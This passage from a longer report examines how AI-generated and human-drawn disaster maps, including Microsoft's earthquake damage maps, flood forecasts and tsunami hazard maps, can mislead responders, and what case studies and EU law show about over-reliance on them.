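On 24 June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck the coast of Venezuela 39 seconds apart, according to the International Charter Space and Major Disasters' *Earthquake in Venezuela*. Microsoft had its first results about 24 hours later, its engineers told González (2026) in *La tecnología geoespacial y la IA analizan los edificios afectados*. An early map of the coastal town of Catia La Mar marked 9,134 of 29,027 buildings (31.5 per cent) as damaged, according to Pulzo's *Gigante tecnológico usó inteligencia artificial para rescate de desaparecidos en Venezuela* (2026).

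Microsoft later mapped a longer stretch of coast that included Catia La Mar. Nueva Prensa's *Microsoft utiliza inteligencia artificial para evaluar daños en edificaciones tras los terremotos* reports 8,410 damaged buildings out of 72,162, with another 3,004 under cloud. That is 724 fewer damaged buildings than the earlier map showed in Catia La Mar alone. Because the second map also showed damage in other towns, more than 724 of the buildings marked as damaged on the first map must have lost that mark on the second.

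The counts alone can't show which map was more accurate. Cloud may have hidden some of the buildings, the analysts may have labelled damage more strictly the second time, or the extra images may have exposed false alarms. An aid agency that used the first map to order one tarpaulin per damaged building would have sent more tarpaulins to Catia La Mar alone than the second map justified for the whole coast.

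Microsoft called the second map preliminary and said checks on the ground would be essential. ENTER.CO's *Microsoft revela qué zonas sufrieron más daños tras los terremotos en Venezuela* reports that Microsoft also compared its predictions with reports from residents, but gives no accuracy score. IFRC, the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation, cites a United Nations count of 856 affected buildings, about a tenth of Microsoft's figure. The two counts probably differ in what they treat as damage and in the area they cover, so the gap doesn't measure the map's error.

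Volunteers checked part of the damage data. In *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOTOSM), a charity whose volunteers map disaster areas, explains that it combined up to three AI sources, one of them Microsoft's. It treated agreement between the sources as a sign of higher confidence, then showed the results to volunteers through an app called MapSwipe. In slides on the project, Sharma presents this human check as a way to limit harm from AI failures and improve the models.

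HOTOSM's *Validated damage areas* counts an area as confirmed damage if more than half of the volunteers mark it as damaged. Otherwise it labels the area "uncertain", so volunteers can't rule damage out. The dataset also records which AI source flagged each area for checking, which suggests that volunteers looked only where software had already found damage. If so, they could catch false alarms but not damage the software missed. Adding some randomly chosen unflagged areas to the volunteers' queue would fix this with little extra work.

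The International Charter, through which space agencies share images after disasters, lists a Venezuelan product as "AI generated, Human validated building damages". A coordinator could easily think this label means that someone also looked at the unmarked buildings.

Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026), which summarises a Microsoft report of 22 September, repeats the company's statement that its maps informed decisions within an hour of the August earthquake in Colombia. If the hour began with the earthquake, a satellite had to photograph the area, an analyst had to receive and label the image, and an agency had to act on the result, all within 60 minutes. After the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, Microsoft needed about four hours after the image was ready to download. The hour in Colombia may have begun when an image or a finished map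 arrived, which would make the claim much less striking.

### Do experts improve an automatic forecast?

A human check takes time, so it is worth doing only if it improves the product. The best evidence from a working service comes from river forecasting, where Eos distinguishes two arrangements. Forecasters "in the loop" routinely interpret and adjust the model's output, while forecasters "over the loop" supervise an automatic forecast and step in only when they think it necessary. The second arrangement saves work but depends on the forecaster noticing a problem, and people using an automated aid are prone to miss problems.

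Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, compared machine-learning models with the forecasts that the California Nevada River Forecast Center issued for 50 locations between 2012 and 2022, from 1 to 96 hours ahead. Staff at the centre make these forecasts by adjusting the output of a conventional river modelling system. Most earlier studies had compared machine learning with simplified models run on past data, which are easier to outperform.

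The centre's forecasts were better than the machine-learning models' forecasts, both in general and for flood alerts. This was true even when the researchers gave the models the weather that actually occurred, while the forecasters had worked from biased weather forecasts. Tran and colleagues conclude that the forecasters' expertise kept the results reliable despite poor rainfall predictions. They report this advantage at all lead times up to 96 hours, but Eos's summary of the same study says that machine learning could do better at very short lead times before its accuracy fell off.

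*Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* reports nearly the opposite pattern over time. It compared a different machine-learning model with official US National Weather Service forecasts, which experts also produce with a physics-based model. The official forecasts were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the machine-learning model was significantly better after that.

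The two studies used different learning models, which may explain why their results conflict. Both favour the experts for forecasts from a few hours to about half a day ahead, the period when a coordinator positions boats and crews. They disagree about forecasts two days ahead, which inform decisions such as moving patients out of a hospital. An agency would need to test both kinds of forecast on its own rivers.

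The case for human adjustment is also weaker than the Californian result suggests, because the centre's forecasts differ from the machine-learning ones in their river model as well as in their human adjustments. The centre's model was set up with local knowledge over many years. To isolate the value of the adjustments, researchers would have to compare that model's forecasts with and without them. In ECO Magazine's *AI Boosts National Weather Model Flood Prediction Accuracy Sixfold*, Tran calls the performance of purely AI-based models on floods "quite poor", but describes a neural network that improves a physical model by correcting its errors, which automates part of the forecaster's job.

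Flood forecasting services differ in how far they have adopted AI. According to *AIFL*, the European and global flood awareness systems still run on physics-based models, and in August 2026 the European weather centre behind them was only exploring machine learning as an addition. Google already issues AI forecasts directly. Matias and Brandt (2026) claim in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* that the company provides river forecasts up to seven days ahead in around 150 countries and partners with official alert agencies in over 100.

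The Californian forecasters could improve on a model because they had information it lacked or handled badly. According to Eos, they recognise model errors and allow for poor input data. An analyst reviewing a finished flood map of the western district lacks this advantage unless also given the emergency calls, gauge readings or street photographs. If the analyst has none of these, requiring a person to approve the map would delay it without making the blank area any more reliable.

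### The first images from Nepal

A satellite has to pass over at the right time before anyone can check a map. On the morning of 26 August 2026, a glacier collapsed in Nepal and sent water, ice and debris nearly 100 kilometres downstream. Hundreds of people died and thousands were missing. ESA published four images five days after the collapse.

| Date | Satellite | Time relative to the collapse |
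|---|---|---|
| 12 August | Sentinel-2 | Two weeks before |
| 24 August | Sentinel-2 | Two days before |
| 26 August | Landsat-9 | About two hours after |
| 27 August | Sentinel-2 | The next day |

An image taken two hours after the event is unusually early, but a flood can still be moving then. If the front travelled at an average of 8 metres per second, it would have covered about 58 kilometres by that time. Villages at the far end of its path would have appeared undamaged because the water would not reach them for almost another hour and a half. Even if every pixel of a map made from that image were correct, rescuers relying on it could be sent to the wrong places by noon.

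The next day's image avoids that problem but may show less water, because torrents drain quickly. It is more useful for showing debris, missing bridges and buried roads. The automatic Copernicus flood service might have added little in the gorges, since its exclusion mask covers much of the terrain like this.

ESA gives the times of the images but not when any map reached the rescue teams. It reports that the International Charter and the Copernicus emergency service were both activated, so analysts were available to turn images into maps. A coordinator needs to know the delay between an image and a usable map in the control room, which is much harder to find than the image times.

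### How a missed flood becomes a low rank

Once a map arrives, someone has to turn it into a list of places to help. *A Method for Rapid Area Prioritisation in Flood Disaster Response* (Schneider, Halekotte and colleagues, 2025) describes PrioReMap, a method for doing this with software. PrioReMap is a research proposal rather than a service in use, but the paper sets out each step from flood layer to ranking, so readers can trace the effect of an error.

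The method divides a city into hexagons, each about 420 metres across in the Cologne example. It feeds four facts about each hexagon into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables that experts can fill in before a flood:

- how many buildings are flooded, compared with other hexagons
- whether a care home or similar facility is flooded
- how much of the hexagon and its six neighbours is still dry
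- whether a road leads out to a distant safe place.

The network returns the probability that the risk to people in the hexagon is none, low, medium or high. The method combines these into one score:

score = 0 × P(none) + 0.33 × P(low) + 0.66 × P(medium) + 1 × P(high)

For example, a hexagon with a 50 per cent chance of high risk, 30 per cent of medium and 20 per cent of low scores 0.5 + 0.198 + 0.066, or about 0.76. A clustering algorithm sorts the hexagons that score above zero into "high priority", "priority" and "exposed". Those that score zero are "safe". In the Cologne example, 202 of the 3,740 hexagons were high priority, 536 were priority, 333 were exposed and 2,669 were safe.

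All four facts depend on the same flood layer, so one missed flood distorts all of them in the same direction. The buildings, care home and surrounding ground appear dry, and the roads appear open. The effect on a crowded hexagon can be large. In Cologne, a hexagon needed more than 203 flooded buildings to count as high density, and about 104 to count as medium. A hexagon with 250 flooded buildings, no care home, and water over 90 per cent of the surrounding area would count as high density, but it would appear dry if the layer missed the flood.

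| What the flood layer captures | Flooded buildings counted | Surrounding area shown as flooded | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the flood | 250 | 90% | High priority |
| 32% of it, the urban recall in Weihui | 80 | 29% | Exposed |
| None of it | 0 | 0% | Safe |

If the map shows a third of the flood in a hexagon, the hexagon drops two categories, into a group that Schneider and colleagues describe as not needing immediate priority. If the map shows none of the flood, the software labels the hexagon the same way as dry ground. The drop is even larger for a hexagon that contains a flooded care home, because the method gives it the maximum score of 1 when the flood is mapped and 0 when the flood layer is blank there.

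An error in one hexagon can also change how its neighbours are classified. Suppose a hexagon has only a few flooded buildings, no way out by road, and water over four of the seven hexagons in its group (57 per cent). It counts as a priority in the Cologne results. If the map misses the flood in one neighbour, the share drops to 43 per cent and the hexagon is classified only as exposed, even though the map of the hexagon itself is correct.

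As with the boats, uneven recall does more harm than low recall. The thresholds for building density are percentiles, so if the map captured 32 per cent of the flooded buildings in every hexagon, the threshold for high density would fall from 203 to about 65, and the town's count of 80 would still pass. The town falls below the actual threshold because the map captures a larger share of the flooded buildings elsewhere.

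Schneider and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 500-year flood, and say that a satellite flood map could replace the simulation because the data have the same structure. But the errors differ, because a hydrological simulation can show flooding in dense streets, whereas a radar service may mask most of central Cologne. The case study shows how the ranking works when the flood layer is complete, but gives a coordinator little guidance on using it with a real satellite map.

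The method could handle unobserved areas better with little change. Its network already accepts a probability for how much of the surrounding ground is dry. If it also accepted one for care homes, a home with a 24 per cent chance of flooding would give a blank hexagon a score of at least 0.24, and the software could no longer label it safe. Schneider and colleagues suggest adding emergency calls as a further input, but warn that an area without calls may have lost its phone network.

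### Records of decisions

Most of the figures that suppliers and aid agencies publish about their maps concern speed or reach. According to Ya Libnan, the World Food Programme says its SKAI tool delivers assessments 13 times faster than manual methods and at 77 per cent lower cost. UN Global Pulse's *AI from Google Research and UN boosts humanitarian disaster response* reports that a tool built to assist human experts let them cover seven times the area in a sixth of the time. Robinson and colleagues say their platform and its predecessors have supported responses to 31 disasters. None of these figures measures whether the maps improved decisions about where to send help.

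Accounts of decisions made using automated maps are short. Catholic Relief Services and Caritas Venezuela used Microsoft's maps to identify badly hit areas and prioritise aid, and the UN's humanitarian office passed the analysis on to other organisations. Ya Libnan notes that this does not show how many lives were saved. The account also omits the details a study of over-reliance would need most, such as which neighbourhoods the map ranked low and whether anyone questioned those rankings.

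Rubble estimates are better documented. UNDP's *The power of data* (2026) describes a rapid assessment after the Venezuelan earthquakes that first put the debris at 1.2 million tonnes. Better imagery and checks on the ground raised the estimate to 2.1 million, which is now the basis of national planning for debris removal. With lorries that carry 20 tonnes, the correction adds 45,000 loads to the first estimate of 60,000. Clearing rubble takes months, so the planners had time to correct the figure before most of the lorries moved. A coordinator sending boats at dawn doesn't have time for that kind of correction.

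Recording rescue decisions would take little effort if the software did most of the logging. For the western district, a useful entry might show that the coordinator opened a map at 06:10, that the image dated from 04:50, that nobody opened the mask layer, that forty calls were waiting and that no boat went. Weeks later, surveyors could add the true extent of the flood. An investigator could then tell a reasonable decision that turned out badly from one made without an easy check. Responders may resist such a log because it could be evidence against them at an inquiry.

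### The instructions that come with a map

Besides the exclusion mask and the likelihood layer, Copernicus supplies advisory flags with its automatic flood maps. These indicate that wind, snow, frost or very dry soil may have made the map less reliable that day. The flags are a separate layer too, so someone printing the map can easily leave them out. The likelihood values cover only ground outside the mask, so they can't help with the western district.

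The instructions for Microsoft's damage maps are more direct. Robinson and colleagues call the maps aids for setting priorities and say that they don't replace validation in the field. The company's engineers also told González that the maps can contain false alarms and miss damage, and that they are no substitute for an inspection.

That instruction is hard to follow literally in the first hours, because sending a crew is often the only way to validate the map. It would be more useful if it also specified how many of their checks agencies should devote to unmarked buildings.

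### European law on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

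Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness alone may achieve little. Other duties in the Act could help a coordinator more. Providers must state the accuracy that users can expect and the known circumstances that affect it, which for a flood map would include dense streets. Users who control the input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. A flood layer that masks out a town would be hard to defend as input to software that ranks that town's districts.

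The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. These logs could show when a coordinator opened a map, but not what other evidence the coordinator had.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the dates for high-risk systems, and the duties for emergency dispatch now start on 2 December 2027.

**Whether the Act covers a flood map** depends on the map's intended purpose. The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems intended to evaluate emergency calls, dispatch emergency responders or prioritize their dispatch. A general flood map does none of these by itself. It shows flooding, and people also use it for insurance, planning and research. Some flood-mapping software may not count as AI under the Act, which isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people.

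A provider can also argue that its system only prepares information for a human assessment. The Act exempts some systems on the list for that reason, as long as they pose no significant risk of harm and don't materially influence the decision. The argument is weak for a map used to decide where the boats go. If a coordinator sends all four boats east because the map is blue there, the map has largely determined the decision.

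The Copernicus flood map probably falls outside the dispatch entry, while software like PrioReMap probably falls inside it if an emergency service uses it to rank districts for its crews. Products that suppliers advertise for emergency response fall between these two cases. Under the Act, a system's purpose depends on promotional material as well as technical documents, so an advertisement that promises to show crews where to go first could help bring a map under the entry. An emergency service that builds a general-purpose AI map into its dispatch software may also take on the provider's duties.

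This division leaves a gap, because the legal duties would apply to the ranking software, while the failure to show a flood would usually originate in the map it uses. A ranking tool can meet every oversight requirement and still label the western district safe if nobody has to tell its users that the flood layer was blank there for lack of data.

American federal agencies use a similar distinction. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) treats AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Whether an automated damage assessment at FEMA meets that test would depend on how staff use it. If it only sets the order of inspections and every house is still visited, the inspectors' findings are the basis for the decision, but if houses marked as undamaged are never visited, the software's output is in effect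 the basis.

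## Disaster case reports in which a map was wrong

Whether a map was in effect the basis for a decision is hard to establish after a disaster, because a wrong map and a bad outcome can occur together without one causing the other. Four questions help to separate them:

- Was the map available in time for the decision?
- Was it wrong at the place that mattered?
- Did the person deciding use it?
- Would other evidence at hand have changed the decision?

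Only four yeses make a case of over-reliance.

People drew all the maps in the cases below, some of them years before the disaster. The cases are therefore better evidence of how people treat a map's edges and blank areas than of how they treat software.

### Kamaishi, 2011

When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011, the coast already had tsunami hazard maps, which specialists had drawn without AI from past tsunamis and assumed earthquakes. According to Mizutani's online disaster prevention course, *防災基礎講座*, the danger zone for the city of Kamaishi followed the furthest reach of the 1896 tsunami, which had a maximum height of 7.9 metres. The 2011 tsunami exceeded 15 metres there and left more than 1,000 of about 40,000 residents dead or missing.

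*Lessons from Disasters* (2013), an article in the government magazine *Highlighting Japan*, attributes some of the deaths along the coast to the maps. It reports that many people outside the mapped zones left too late because they believed a tsunami wouldn't reach them, and that many of the casualties came from those areas. If so, the answer to the first three questions would be yes, but the article gives no figures.

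Iwate Prefecture's *避難に関する課題*, a list of evacuation problems raised by an expert committee, puts the "casualty rate" outside the mapped zone in Kamaishi's Unosumai district at 86 per cent. Read literally, this means that 86 per cent of the people outside the zone died or were injured, which is hard to believe in a city that lost about one resident in forty. It may instead mean that 86 per cent of the district's casualties came from outside the zone.

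Even then, the figure wouldn't show that the map misled anyone. If 86 of every 100 people in the flooded part of Unosumai lived outside the mapped zone, researchers would expect 86 per cent of the casualties to come from there even if nobody had seen the map. To detect an effect of the map, they would have to compare death rates inside and outside the zone where the water was equally deep.

Ushiyama, Honma and colleagues (2014), in *Relationship between Primary Causes and Rate of Victim*, used the addresses of 5,485 victims to calculate a death rate for each half-kilometre square of the coast, and found that water depth was one factor. Takahashi and Matsuta (2015), in *What Differentiated Local Casualties Caused by the Tsunami?*, found that death rates in Kamaishi and three other municipalities varied widely between villages with the same level of building damage, so something besides the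 force of the water made a difference. Trust in the map could be part of the reason, but so could the distance to high ground or the age of the residents. Iwate's committee also thought that the sea walls might have delayed evacuation by making people feel safe.

Other evidence that afternoon was mixed. The shaking was a strong reason to leave, and the Japan Meteorological Agency issued a major tsunami warning soon after. But *津波被災自治体の初動対応* (Japan Society of Civil Engineers, 2014), a case study of Kamaishi's crisis managers, records that the tsunami was higher than the agency had first announced. A resident who compared the map with that first height could have found that the two official sources agreed, although both were too low.

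### The school on the third floor

The clearest case of a decision based partly on the map comes from Unosumai Elementary School. *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*, from the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta, reports that pupils gathered on the third floor because the building was undamaged and the area lay outside the presumed flood zone. When the teachers saw students from the junior high school next door running for higher ground and shouting that a tsunami was coming, they took the children out of the building.

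This case comes close to a yes on all four questions. The map was available at the school and wrong there, it was part of the reason for staying, and other evidence changed the decision. The teachers over-relied on the map for a few minutes, but corrected this in time because they happened to see people acting on a different judgement.

The older students had learned to distrust the map. Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University, had worked with Kamaishi's schools since 2004. In *INTERVIEW/ Toshitaka Katada* (Kurosawa, 2013), he describes telling children whose homes were in "safe" areas that the map was based on the 1896 tsunami, and asking them whether the next tsunami would be the same.

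The students didn't stop at the designated refuge either. Wedge, a Japanese magazine, reports that the cliff behind it looked ready to collapse, so one boy suggested going higher. The tsunami engulfed the refuge soon after they left.

Five of Kamaishi's 3,000 or so elementary and junior high pupils died. At the death rate of the city as a whole, about 75 would have died. That comparison overstates the effect of the teaching, because children can run uphill faster than elderly residents, and many were at school in supervised groups. They had also practised evacuating. Wedge puts tsunami education in the city's elementary schools at between 5 and 15 hours a year. The outcome can't show how many lives were saved by distrust of the map in particular.

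Distrust also has drawbacks. Katada complained in the same interview that a recent tsunami warning had kept children at school until midnight, and said that people can't keep overreacting. Kamaishi City's *釜石からのメッセージ* (2025), a collection of survivors' messages, instead tells people to flee even where no past tsunami has reached, and to flee the 101st time after a hundred needless evacuations.

The survivors' rule makes sense for a resident. Even if only one evacuation in 101 is necessary, leaving is right as long as staying for the real tsunami would be more than a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary trip up a hill. An emergency coordinator can't apply the same rule to boats, because a boat sent to a dry district isn't available to a flooded one, while a family's unnecessary climb takes nothing from anyone else. The coordinator needs some idea of which blank areas on the map are doubtful,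 and Katada's question about where the map came from is a good way to start.

### What the courts made of the maps

At Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, 74 pupils and 10 staff died. Hayashi, in *Okawa Elementary School Calamity in Ishinomaki City*, reports that the city's hazard map showed a tsunami running 3.5 kilometres up from the mouth of the Kitakami River, and that the school stood half a kilometre beyond that limit. The tsunami needed to run only about a seventh further than predicted to reach the school. Hayashi calls that distance a margin of error on flat land, and notes that the map carried a note about earthquakes that cause unexpectedly large tsunamis.

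The families of 23 pupils sued, and the courts disagreed about how far the map excused the school. Jiji Press' *大川小遺族の勝訴確定* reports that the Sendai District Court in 2016 cited the map as a reason staff could not necessarily have foreseen the tsunami. The court still found them liable for failing to evacuate the children properly once the danger had arisen.

In 2018 the Sendai High Court went further and also found the city and prefecture negligent in their preparations before the tsunami, according to PreventionWeb's *Japan*, a news report on the ruling. *Study on the Judgement Framework for Tsunami Inundation Prediction and Composite Damage* (Nakashima, Hatano and colleagues, 2020), a technical note from a government institute, describes a judgment in the case that the authorities should have predicted combined damage, in which the earthquake breaks the river bank and the tsunami then floods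 the land behind it. On that view, a school beside a river couldn't rely only on being outside the line on the hazard map. The Japan Times (2019) reported that the Supreme Court upheld the award of about ¥1.44 billion.

The High Court's position is the more useful one for anyone who plans with hazard maps, because it makes the planner responsible for asking which failures the mapmakers left out. The judgments help answer the question about other evidence, but they concern what the school should have foreseen and don't establish whether its staff kept the children there because of the map.

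A court case in the nearby city of Higashimatsushima involved the same kind of map. A nine-year-old girl had reached the gymnasium of Nobiru Elementary School, but the school let a classmate's parents take her home, where the tsunami killed her. The city argued that nobody could have foreseen this because her home lay outside the hazard zone. The Japan Times (2016) quotes the judge as saying that the principal could have predicted the danger because the girl's route home crossed the zone. The city also said that power cuts had made it hard to get information, but according to Nepal Sandesh, the judge replied that staff could have used car radios and televisions.

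The court used the map as evidence that the school had ignored a hazard shown on it. But keeping the girl at the gymnasium might not have saved her, because at least 13 people died there. The city had designated the school as an evacuation site. The Japan Times (2017) reported that the High Court upheld the award for the girl but rejected a claim over an 86-year-old woman who died at the school. Mizutani warns that most refuges on hazard maps are meant for temporary stays, whereas people fleeing a tsunami need to reach high ground immediately.

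PreventionWeb describes a study which found that 88.2 per cent of the buildings damaged in 2011 stood where a 1980 government inventory had shown a high risk of at least one hazard. That figure alone does not show that better evidence was available, because it does not measure how many undamaged buildings also stood in high-risk areas. If the inventory rated most of the inhabited coast as high-risk for some hazard, it would have covered most of the damage without helping a school choose where to evacuate.

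Japan has since changed what its maps show. Iwate Prefecture's *津波浸水想定について* explains that planners now plan evacuations for the largest class of tsunami and design sea walls for a smaller, more frequent one. This moves the mapped flood boundary inland, so fewer people will live just beyond it, but more people will evacuate unnecessarily. In *Risk Assessment and Hazard Mapping*, a World Bank note on the disaster, Sagara and Saito also advise planning for the worst case but caution that tsunami hazard assessments will always have limits and uncertainties.

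### Damage tags after Typhoon Haiyan

Typhoon Haiyan crossed the central Philippines on 8 November 2013. Volunteers from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team used satellite images to tag buildings as undamaged, damaged or destroyed. Like damage-mapping software, they could see the buildings only from above.

REACH's *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) describes how the humanitarian research initiative and the American Red Cross checked volunteers' damage tags on the ground. Locally hired university students inspected 1,340 buildings in six municipalities. Their maps showed each building's outline and number but not its tag, so the tags couldn't influence them. Because some damage is invisible from above, the study counted a partly damaged building as correctly tagged if the volunteers had called it undamaged.

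Only 36 per cent of the volunteers' tags were right, and 26 per cent in urban areas. The volunteers tagged 33 per cent of buildings as destroyed, while the students found that 14 per cent were. The breakdown below is worse than the headline figure. REACH published most of these numbers, and the two marked "about" are calculated from its totals.

| Volunteers' tag | Share of all buildings | Actually destroyed | Destroyed or with major damage |
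|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 33% | 16% | 59% |
| Damaged | 29% | 8% | about 51% |
| Undamaged | 38% | about 17% | 50% |
| All buildings | 100% | 14% | 53% |

Buildings that volunteers had tagged "undamaged" were about as likely to have been destroyed as those tagged "destroyed", so an aid worker who chose houses by their tags would have done little better than one who chose at random. The map showed more than twice as many destroyed buildings as there were, yet volunteers had tagged nearly half of the buildings that were destroyed as undamaged.

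The check itself may explain some of the disagreement. The students had no engineering background, and they started 20 days after the typhoon, whereas the volunteers had worked from images 7 to 10 days after it. Owners had time to repair buildings in between, which could explain why some buildings tagged as destroyed looked better on the ground, but not why half of those tagged as undamaged looked much worse.

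REACH mainly blames the images. At one-metre resolution, a habitable house with a badly damaged roof can look destroyed, and damage to walls doesn't show. When the researchers rechecked a sample of buildings wrongly tagged "undamaged", nearly all of them seemed intact in the images.

The tagging rules made this worse. Volunteers had to leave a building's tag unchanged if the image was unclear, but an unchanged tag meant "undamaged". This is the same error as coding unobserved ground as dry. The interim report, REACH's *Groundtruthing OpenStreetMap Damage Assessment Review* (2014), recommended a separate tag for unclear images. It also counted 374 structures missing from the map. Many were small shelters of poorer families that the images couldn't show, so those families would have been left out of any damage count, however carefully the volunteers worked.

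Volunteers overstated destruction mostly in Tacloban, the city that dominated the news. REACH hypothesises that the coverage led them to expect ruins and to see them in blurred images, though Tacloban's dense building is another possible reason. There is stronger evidence that publicity affected where people looked. Image suppliers followed media accounts and targeted Tacloban dozens of times, while many damaged areas went uncovered. The volunteers mapped Carles only after the Red Cross asked them to. They overstated no damage there, but only 39 per cent of their tags were right.

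The interim report concluded that the tags were "not reliable enough to utilize for damage analysis and recovery planning". For future disasters, REACH advised suppliers to release images within 24 to 48 hours and advised volunteers to compare each building with a picture from before the storm. It also recommended training and testing new volunteers, having skilled volunteers check the results, and mapping buildings in disaster-prone areas in advance.

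The damage tags came too late for rescue but early enough to guide shelter aid, though REACH's reports describe no decision that rested on them. Aid workers did use the volunteers' street maps. Mother Jones' *How Online Mapmakers Are Helping the Red Cross Save Lives* describes a Red Cross specialist who took more than 50 paper maps to the Philippines. A street map can be excellent even when the damage layer on top of it is nearly worthless, and general statements that agencies "relied on" volunteer mapping don't distinguish between the two layers.

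### Federal flood zones in North Carolina and Texas

FEMA's flood maps show long-term hazard zones in the United States. Porter (2025), in *FEMA's flood maps often miss dangerous flash flood risks, leaving homeowners unprepared*, describes two disasters that exposed gaps in the maps. Hurricane Helene flooded unmapped areas around Asheville, North Carolina, in 2024. On 4 July 2025, a flash flood killed more than 130 people in the Texas Hill Country, including Kerr County, where the maps leave out flood risk along smaller creeks.

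Porter attributes the gaps to how FEMA makes the maps. They cover rivers and coasts but largely exclude flooding from intense rain, they depend on historical records, and a new one takes five to seven years on average. He works for First Street, which produces competing maps, so his comparison of the two needs some care. A First Street map that marks more of Kerr County shows that the two models differ, but judging which is better would require comparing both with the area that flooded.

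Flooding outside the line doesn't by itself prove that a map was wrong. If a country had 3,000 places that flooded independently, about six floods a year would go beyond the 0.2 per cent line even if every map were perfect. The missing creeks are a more serious fault, because nobody had assessed them for this kind of flood.

Porter connects these maps with decisions about insurance, building codes and land use. People made those decisions years before the flood, and they affected how many homes stood in its path and how many owners could afford to rebuild. He doesn't connect the maps with any decision about warnings, evacuation or rescue. A dispatcher also has little reason to consult a map of long-term risk once a river is rising, since it shows nothing about that night's rain. FEMA had mapped Camp Mystic, a site in Kerr County that the flood struck, but Porter complains that the map may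 have understated the danger.

### Why an inquiry may not record a misdirected crew

Put to the seven cases, the four questions give these answers.

| Case | Available in time? | Wrong at the place that mattered? | Used for the decision? | Would other evidence have changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents outside mapped tsunami zones | Yes | Yes | Reported, without figures | Probably |
| Unosumai Elementary | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes, and it did |
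| Okawa Elementary | Yes | Yes | Not settled by the rulings | Yes, in the High Court's view |
| Nobiru Elementary | Yes | At her home, but not on the way | Argued only at trial | Yes, in the court's view |
| Haiyan damage tags | For shelter aid | Yes, often | Not shown | A visit would have |
| Helene flood zones | Yes | Yes | For insurance and building | Not tested |
| Kerr County flood zones | Yes | Along small creeks | For insurance and building | Not tested |

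None of these cases involved an automated map sending rescuers to the wrong place, so they can't show how often that happens. Official reviews could easily omit such a case, though they are the obvious place to look for an answer.

Errors in a hazard map can go unreported, partly because a control room logs only the crews it sends. If a coordinator never considers a flooded district, there is no log entry to investigate, and crews rarely visit places that the map shows as dry. If a boat reaches the district six hours late, blocked roads or dead phone lines could also explain the delay, and a newer map may have replaced the one the coordinator used.

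Investigators also answer the questions they are given, which may not include how a map was used. The Okawa judges had to decide whether public bodies had failed in their duties, and the families waited more than eight years for a final ruling on that. The judges did not need to establish which map a teacher had in mind at the time. Investigators of a flood response usually ask whether warnings went out and who gave the orders, and they can answer both questions without examining the maps.

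The same gaps in the records also obscure cases in which a map helped. When a map leads a crew to a street that nobody had reported, the log shows only an ordinary rescue. The small number of such reports is therefore not evidence that the maps don't help.

If disaster reviews didn't mention map errors, that would be weak evidence that none occurred. To illustrate with invented rates, if an automated map misdirected a crew in one flood response out of 20, and reviews noticed this one time in five, one review in 100 would mention it. Someone who read 30 reviews would have a 74 per cent chance of finding no mention of such an error. An inquiry would do better to start with the places where people waited longest for help and check what the control room's map showed there at the time.
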